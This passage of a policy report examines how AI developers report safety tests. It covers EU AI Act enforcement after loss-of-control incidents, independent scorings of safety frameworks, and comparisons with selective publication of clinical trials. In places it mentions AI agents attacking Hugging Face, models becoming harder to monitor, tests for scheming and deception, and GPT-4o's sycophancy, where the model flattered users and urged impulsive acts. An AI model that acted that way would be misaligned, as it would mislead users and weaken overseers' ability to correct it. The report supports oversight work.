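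A less prominent rule about testing after release may be the most useful check. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, and to the equivalent version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. If signatories apply this rule generously, outsiders could test some of the claims in the full report without having read it. But each signatory chooses the evaluators, using criteria that it publishes.

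Confidential reporting therefore works best alongside a good public summary. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that campaign on AI policy. The groups point out that the Act's strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including test results and the amount of computing used.

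### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to models, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A further regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises, took effect on 10 August. It covers how the Commission tests models and appoints independent experts, and how a company can see the file and answer preliminary findings before the Commission fines it.

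The AI Office sent its first formal information requests later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The AI Office told more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data to provide them and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. It also asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The Commission did not name them.

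Such a request must warn the company that it can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, according to Mondaq. Because the fines cover incomplete answers, an EU official who asks for every test of a certain kind may only have to show that the company left one out. Under SB 53, by contrast, the Attorney General would have to show that an omission made a statement misleading, and the company could plead good faith. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself.

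The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had given the AI Office some documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*) cited a Euronews report that officials found these insufficient and sent formal requests, but had not confirmed it independently. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on whether developers can still monitor their models (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

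The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained why in an interview published three days later (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

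Her account shows a limit of confidential reporting. The AI Office can demand far more than California can, but it still had to ask how many incidents had happened. Companies may be reluctant to report incidents, and they can't report the ones they haven't noticed. According to Uuk, the November questions also covered which incidents affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

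The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

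A formal case would have to deal with the AI Act's exemption for research. Constantin reports that some lawyers think it puts the testing of unreleased models beyond the Commission's reach. On that reading, the exemption would cover the Hugging Face attack. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that officials could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code gives that approach some support, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But a voluntary code can't widen the Act, and OpenAI could argue that it had promised more than the law required.

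The Commission might have an easier case if it focused on models already on sale. An incident involving a similar model is one of the code's grounds for updating a Model Report. If OpenAI's experimental models were similar enough to one that Europeans were already using, the AI Office could ask whether OpenAI had reconsidered its justification for that model after July, even if the office had no power over the experiment.

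## What independent reviewers found in the published reports

Unlike the AI Office, academics and campaign groups can't demand unpublished results, so they work with the documents developers put on their websites. Several groups have scored those documents systematically, and the scores are mostly low. But some reviewers looked at what companies had promised, while others looked at which tests they had reported. Only a few comparisons put a developer's result next to someone else's result for the same model.

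### What companies promise in their frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did the study at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject in moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% if nothing is missing. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas.

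| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
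| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The bottom row shows a hypothetical framework that combines the best passage any company has written on each criterion. It would score almost three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by borrowing from their competitors. Borrowing would help much less with risk analysis, where even the combined framework would score only 28%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used unmeasurable terms such as "severe".

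Some of the lowest scores are relevant to selective reporting. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of danger it hadn't listed. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left a danger off the list. Under SB 53, a large developer must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, so a danger missing from the framework may also be missing from its reports. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

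The study grades companies on what they promise, so a company could score 100% and then keep none of its promises, while a careful company with a short framework would do badly. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even if it is far too high to be useful. This helps explain why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, although the website AI Lab Watch, which considered more than the frameworks, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

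xAI's framework shows how much a reader can miss by looking only at the final text. An early draft set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for hacking when xAI released it in July 2025, and the final framework, which xAI published in August, no longer contained them. A draft binds nobody, and xAI may have had other reasons for the change. But the final framework gives no hint that the company had already released a model that exceeded its earlier limits.

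SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this, and G42 may have scored well without generous marking, since a company that takes SaferAI's advice will probably cover the subjects SaferAI considers important. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for bias. Some scores are now out of date. The study assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, not the one that took effect in February 2026.

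### Which dangers they report testing for

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies did as well as what they promised. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

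The most useful part for this subject is a sheet that compares what each company reported about dangerous capabilities in its leading model:

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research | Scheming or deception | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
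| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Counted with deception |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One score, not presented as a risk test | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No |

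The answer "yes" covers very different amounts of work. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI described tests comparing its models' answers with those of experts with doctorates, results from outside evaluators, and a reward scheme for people who found jailbreaks. xAI reported scores for laboratory knowledge and similar skills but didn't assign Grok 4.1 a risk tier. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests but described the changes.

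A "No" can also be misleading. Meta tested whether Muse Spark could help with social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords or access), but the institute listed this under hacking. Chinese companies are even harder to compare. They must carry out security assessments and file information with regulators, so some test results may exist that the public can't see. However, the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers the most extreme risks.

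None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for the model in the table, although such trials give the most direct evidence of whether a model helps people do harm. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7. In one, experts with doctorates had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since GPT-5. Google didn't mention one in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro either, though Panoplia Laboratories, an outside body, had earlier run a randomised trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. These trials are slow, and a company may reasonably skip one for a slightly better model, but a series of small improvements can add up to a large one that has not been tested in a human trial.

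OpenAI was the only company to say when its outside tests took place relative to its own use of the model. It told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The answer was candid, but worrying given the Hugging Face attack a few weeks later.

The overall grades are less useful than the sheet. The experts could weight the 37 indicators within each area as they liked, and not every expert graded every area. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could disagree with that call and still report its tests honestly. One of the experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group that criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The index also converts OpenAI's score of 2.28 to a C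 in one part and a C+ in another, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

The institute also had to assume that the companies' reports were true. It acknowledges that it often couldn't tell whether a company had done poor safety work or had done good work and published little about it.

### Transparency about everything else

Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives companies a broader score. Its third edition covered 13 companies, and the average score was 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year. IBM scored highest, with 95.

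The two averages aren't directly comparable, so the drop may not reflect a collapse in openness. The researchers rewrote the indicators for the December 2025 edition and made several of them stricter. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, which would have changed the average even if the other companies had behaved the same. Stanford University (2025) gives the new average as 40 and tells readers to keep the new criteria in mind.

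The index also contains little detail about safety findings. Its indicators cover the whole process of making and selling a model and treat risk tests only in general terms. If ten of the hundred points were for risk tests, a company could publish nothing about them and still score 90. IBM's high score is therefore weak evidence of how well it reports dangerous behaviour, and so are other companies' low scores.

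### Whether the results support the conclusion

A company can report every test and still not explain why the results mean that its model is safe. Stein-Perlman (2025) criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for leaving this explanation out of their reports on dangerous capabilities. He published the critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, on his blog, ailabwatch, in June 2025.

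His example is OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. That ability would have put o3 in the High risk tier, so OpenAI was claiming that o3 did not quite have it.

The evidence was four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI said o3 was close to saturating one of them, meaning the test would soon be too easy to measure further progress. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. Taken alone, these results suggest o3 might well be dangerous.

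OpenAI's conclusion could still have been right, but it didn't follow from the scores alone. Perhaps a novice with expert written advice would still fail at the laboratory bench. Google uses laboratory trials for a similar reason, because written tests measure practical skill poorly. Or perhaps OpenAI thought that a dangerous model would have to beat the experts by much more. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI didn't explain how it had reached its conclusion or what result would have changed its mind. Without that explanation, readers couldn't check the conclusion even if they trusted all four scores.

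The other two companies' reports had similar gaps. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, but didn't compare them with human scores. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than an older model on three simulated networks. The older model had already broken into two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 had no dangerous hacking abilities.

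Anthropic also changed how it described one of its biology tests. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had said the test was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it didn't repeat the warning and said only that the new models were below the threshold. Anthropic may have relied on other tests by then, but someone who read only the newer report would have found the result more reassuring than the earlier warning justified.

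Stein-Perlman's review is one person's reading of a few reports, without a scoring system, and he says he cherry-picked some of his examples. The reports have also changed since. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High for biology and explained that the model had stayed below preset numerical thresholds on the tests most relevant to the Critical rating. That is much closer to the explanation missing from the o3 report. A narrower review, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared recent reports with the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed and still found areas where reporting was limited.

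### Harms that developers leave to outsiders

System cards cover dangerous capabilities far more than everyday harms. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. They scored each on seven topics, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

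The averages for four large developers, across the models in the study, were:

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
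| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Conditions of data and moderation workers | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Developers report most about sensitive content, and several interviewees said that companies worry about its effect on their reputation. They report least about the people who label data and screen harmful material, a subject that appeared in only 8% of release reports. Independent researchers cover bias and unequal performance well, because anyone with access to a model can test for them. But they can't measure a company's wage bill or electricity use without its help, so those usually go unreported unless the company discloses them.

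Across all topics, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and independent ones 2.64. The real gap is probably smaller. Reuel and colleagues found independent studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, so they included only studies that had something to report, but they counted developers' reports even on topics the reports didn't cover. A system card that gave bare scores on two topics and omitted the other five would average 0.57, no matter how good those two tests were.

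The researchers also found that reporting had declined, particularly on bias and the environment. Meta described bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest. But the overall trend is uneven. The average for new models rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third.

The study's ten anonymous interviews with people at developers give some rare evidence about motives. One interviewee said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies avoided reporting environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. A third explanation was that nobody had good tests for some of these harms. Ten people don't represent the whole industry, but the remarks about bias and the environment describe choices about what to disclose, not just a lack of time or methods.

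The study provides little information about catastrophic risk because it left out biosecurity tests and the joint evaluations by bodies such as UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research. Some of its authors also work at organisations whose models it scored, including Hugging Face and EleutherAI. Both received low average scores, which shows no obvious sign of favouritism.

### The same model, tested twice

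None of these reviews can show that a developer hid a bad result, because reviewers can't see the tests it didn't publish. Suppose one company runs ten safety tests on a model and publishes only the six that went well, while another runs six and publishes them all. If their reports are equally detailed, both companies get the same score. A third company that runs four tests and publishes all four will probably score lower than either, even though it has been more honest than the first.

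Readers can check a developer's score against an outsider's test of the same model. In dangerous-capability tests, a low score makes a model look safer, so if a developer under-reported, its score would be lower than the outsider's.

Stein-Perlman found such a difference in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people several hours each. On the same part of the benchmark, Anthropic scored Claude 3.6 Sonnet at 0.21, while METR had scored it at 0.51. Anthropic scored the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.24, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models.

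Anthropic said its tests showed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. *new website analyzing ai companies model evals*, a post about Stein-Perlman's companion site, argues that at least one of those tests substantially understated the model's ability. Anthropic had warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspected this was because Anthropic had done less than METR to draw out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it weaker tools or fewer attempts. He said there might be a good reason for this, but that Anthropic should give it.

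In a more extreme case, other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model wasn't dangerous at hacking turned out to be correct, but the original tests didn't justify it.

Differences this large can arise without bad faith. Google raised one of its AI research scores from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow the model several attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries, but later reported single-attempt results on AI research tasks. Neither way of counting is false, but a single attempt is a poor guide to what a user willing to retry could achieve.

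Outside reviewers don't always get more alarming results than developers do. GPT-5.3-Codex looked more capable in OpenAI's simulated network attacks than in Irregular's separate test. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than earlier models, while Apollo Research found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. In both cases, OpenAI and the outside reviewer used different tests, so these comparisons are weaker than the one on RE-Bench.

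Outside results can be selective too. Many reach the public through the developer's system card, and some developers pay their outside testers. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes these contracted tests from fully independent ones, which don't have this conflict of interest. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether outside testers found fewer problems because the model was safer or because they had less access to it.

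*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is how testing should work, but if a system card covers only the repaired model, readers can't compare the developer's original findings with those of the government testers, and the developer's first round of tests will look better than it was.

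Even a perfect match between model and test wouldn't show whether weak testing was deliberate, because a developer that tests weakly on purpose gets the same low score as one that lacks the skill to test well. The company's other results might be a better clue. If it gives a model eight attempts at a coding benchmark it wants to advertise, but only one at a test of dangerous abilities, it can't easily blame the weaker testing on a lack of skill.

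## Clinical trials: a legal duty to publish results and how well it was kept

Medical researchers have been able to count unpublished trials because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug, keeps its own record of trials. Reviewers of system cards can't count the safety tests that a developer kept to itself. A 2007 US law also requires many of the people who run trials to post their results publicly. The law is 18 years older than SB 53, so there is much more evidence of compliance with it.

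### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

A drug company sends the FDA its plan for a trial before starting it, including exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. When the company applies to sell the drug, it has to report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians use to check its analysis. It can't quietly drop a failed trial from this record or replace a measure that gave disappointing results with one that gave better results.

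Doctors mostly rely on what appears in journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal publications with FDA reviews for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article gave a positive result instead | No article found |
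|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A trial was questionable if, for example, the drug failed on the main measure but did well on several others. In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 51% of the full set of trials to be positive. Of the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, nine left out the result on the main measure and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable result.

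The drugs also looked more effective in the journals. Turner and colleagues measured effect size, the difference between the average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the typical spread between patients. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, or 32% higher. Unpublished trials seem to account for more than half of the gap. The FDA's figures for the published trials alone give an effect size of 0.37, so leaving out the unpublished ones added about 0.06. The remaining 0.04 came from how the articles presented their results.

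The drugs still beat the placebo in the full record, so the journal articles misled doctors only about how well the drugs worked. The full record showed that results had been published selectively, but Turner and colleagues could not tell from it who was responsible. Companies may not have submitted the papers, or journals may have rejected them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs on the follow-up's slightly different count). Six other negative trials were never published, and the last two appeared only in a combined article, which led with a positive result that depended on a different way of handling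 patients who dropped out. The exaggeration in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and to about zero when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. With only 30 trials, these figures are rough.

Five of the six missing trials were of one drug, vilazodone. Journals published the drug's two positive trials but none of its five negative ones. The follow-up lists a public registration number for none of the six missing trials but for 22 of the other 24. The missing trials may lack numbers because they were older, but we would also expect this pattern if registration makes a trial harder to leave unpublished.

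### The public register and the 2007 law

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register of trials, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors announced that their journals would accept only trials registered in advance. The editors had no legal power, but researchers badly wanted to publish in their journals, and registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005.

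The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 then made registration a legal duty for many trials. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains that the organisation or doctor responsible must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must post the results within a year of the primary completion date, when they take the last measurement for the trial's main outcome. They can ask for more time if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

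The law did not cover most of the 500,000 studies on the register in 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. For instance, it doesn't cover the earliest drug trials or tests of behavioural treatments. In October 2020, 30 British universities had 1,468 trials on the register that had finished more than a year earlier but had no results posted there. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that the law applied to only four of those trials. SB 53 leaves a similar gap, because it covers only catastrophic risk.

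People also disagreed for a decade about which trials the law covered. A detailed government rule settled most of this in 2017, and the first trial results under it were due in January 2018. SB 53 has unclear terms too, such as "substantially modified", and California has no equivalent rule to explain them.

### Who reported on time

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify as due to report under the new rule by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (41%) had results on the register within the one-year limit. Counting late reports, 2,686 (64%) had results there, and the other 1,523 had none. The typical delay was 424 days, about two months over the limit.

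DeVito and colleagues measured whether results appeared, not what they contained, so the 1,523 unreported trials don't show that sponsors were hiding bad results. Drug companies, which have the most to gain from hiding a failure, were more likely to comply than universities and hospitals. The US government did worst, reporting 31% of its trials on time. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few, so much of the problem was probably a lack of staff and routine. However, overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had run them.

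Companies comply best when they need the FDA's approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) covers trials that supported the approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies posted results for 10 of the 101 trials from before the law applied and for all 41 from afterwards, 32 of them within 30 days of the drug's approval. SB 53 also ties its main report to something the developer cares about, releasing a model, but the developer doesn't need the state's permission to release it.

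### Large fines that nobody has paid

The FDA can fine a sponsor about $10,000 for each day a trial's results are overdue. After 100 days the fine would reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the agency could have collected more than $4 billion by September 2019. They found no record of any fine, and an FDA official told them the agency wanted voluntary compliance.

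Not much had changed by 2026. In April, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. That is slightly lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found, but the FDA may have identified the relevant trials differently. The agency had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

The FDA's next steps after a reminder are a private warning, called a pre-notice, and then a formal notice of noncompliance. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* reports that the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight notices since 2021. The eight notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page went to five companies, a foundation and two doctors, and the page listed no penalties in July. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026)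 reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October.

The notices seem to work when the FDA sends them. Ocugen posted the results of a failed eye drug trial within the 30 days it was given, and Acceleron posted results for a cancer drug it had abandoned, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. The advocacy group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the agency to send more notices and start issuing fines. The FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused the request for fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

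A team at Oxford has done some of the regulator's work through its website, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which lists each overdue trial and ranks the sponsors. The register gives each trial's completion date, so a computer can work out which sponsors are late without anyone leaking information or reading the results.

### Outcomes that changed along the way

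Researchers can report a trial's results on time and still mislead readers by changing the outcome they set out to measure. Suppose researchers test a drug that does nothing and measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one will look significant is 64%. If they have to name one main outcome in advance, the chance that it will look significant is only 5%.

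In late 2015, a team at Oxford checked five leading medical journals for undisclosed changes to trial outcomes (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). They compared the outcomes reported in 67 newly published trials with those the researchers had named before starting, using the trial's plan or, if that wasn't public, its entry in a register. Changing an outcome was acceptable if the article disclosed it, but 58 trials had undisclosed discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

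The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to accept when their articles included several unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also said that readers could compare the documents themselves, but the comparison took the Oxford team between one and seven hours per trial.

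The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* had a better argument. They said that outcomes chosen at the start can turn out to be poor, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a good reason to change an outcome, but not to leave the change unreported. COMPare also didn't try to judge whether the changes made the treatments look better, so its figures measure how often articles departed from their plans, not how often they misled anyone about a drug.

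### What made the selection visible

| Part of the system | What it let outsiders find | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A register entry made at the start | Trials that never reported | None that the public can see |
| Outcomes named in advance | Results that researchers swapped or dropped | Some frameworks name tests and thresholds, but developers can change them |
| A complete file held by someone else | How many failures were missing, and how much that mattered | The EU's AI Office should receive all relevant results |
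| A public list of late reporters | Which sponsors broke the deadline | Anyone can see that a system card is late, but not that a test is missing |
| Fines | Nothing so far, because the FDA hasn't used them | Both California and the EU can impose them |

The FDA's complete file did the most to expose selective reporting. The FDA knows which trials to expect because it has seen the plans. An important weakness of the AI Office's version is that the office learns about most tests from the developer's report, so it can't easily tell whether the developer has left one out. Proposals to register AI tests in advance are meant to solve this.

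Turner and colleagues also had to get the FDA's reviews. For the eight older drugs, they used copies that their colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA had put its reviews of the other four online. The reports that AI developers send to regulators are mostly confidential, so a researcher who wanted to repeat the antidepressant study for AI models would struggle to get the documents, even if a regulator had them all.

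### Where the comparison breaks down

Turner and colleagues studied whether drugs worked. Evidence about side effects would be more comparable to AI safety findings, but they have less of it. They had earlier found, though, that articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious harms incompletely. Drugs and AI models also differ in larger ways.

A drug stays the same for decades, so a result posted a year late is still useful to the next patient, but a developer can change an AI model within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after the full GPT-5.6. Under a one-year deadline, results for the older model could have arrived long after most users had switched. Turner's 2008 paper exposed selective reporting on drugs that the FDA had approved as early as 1987. After a similar delay, the same finding about an AI model would be almost useless except as history.

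Trials are also slow, expensive and hard to hide. Those in the follow-up typically enrolled more than 400 patients, and the doctors and patients involved all knew that a trial was taking place. An AI developer can run a test overnight, and repeat it, without anyone outside noticing. If a model misbehaves in 10% of attempts and the developer runs a test of 100 attempts ten times, the best run will usually show a failure rate of 6% or less. Requiring developers to register every run would produce an enormous list of mostly trivial entries, while a rule limited to important tests would need someone to define "important". Because the tests are cheap, however, an outsider with access to the model can repeat them, which almost nobody can afford to do with a drug trial.

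The antidepressant trials all compared a drug with a placebo in people with depression, so Turner and colleagues could put the results on one scale and calculate that the published ones exaggerated the drugs' effect by 32%. AI developers have no agreed way to measure deception or how much a model helps with hacking. METR's score for one Claude model was more than double Anthropic's on the same tasks. When honest testers differ that much, a 32% exaggeration would be very hard to detect.

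Drug trial results rarely help anyone hurt people, so the law can require nearly all of them to be public. Some AI results are too dangerous to publish, but it is rarely dangerous to disclose that a test took place. A register entry stating that a developer had finished a biological study with 100 novices in May would help an attacker very little, and everyone else could see from it that there was a result to ask about.

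## Proposals for standard failure measures and outside checks

A register of tests would help outsiders notice a missing result only if the developer had run the test. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. This was a serious fault, and OpenAI had not tried to measure it. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

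OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them.

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before the full release:

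- automated tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality;
- safety tests, mostly of the harm a malicious user could do, but also of the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health;
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks";
- a trial with a small number of users, known as an A/B test, which compared their reactions to the new and old versions.

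None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had tests for deception and made-up facts, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

Some of the staff who tried the model said it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released the update because the automated results looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers. The testers had only a vague feeling, which is a weak argument for delaying a product when every metric looks fine. A measured rate of sycophancy would have given them numerical evidence to support their concern.

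The user trial was a particularly poor check for this fault, because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and believes this probably made the model more agreeable. The company therefore trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to decide whether the training had worked.

After restoring the old version, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even without precise measurements. It also promised to explain the known limitations of smaller updates. That August, it reported in its GPT-5 system card that GPT-4o had scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's standard version 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes mental-health tests in which simulated users try to draw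 out bad answers. The company made these improvements voluntarily.

### What a comparable failure rate needs

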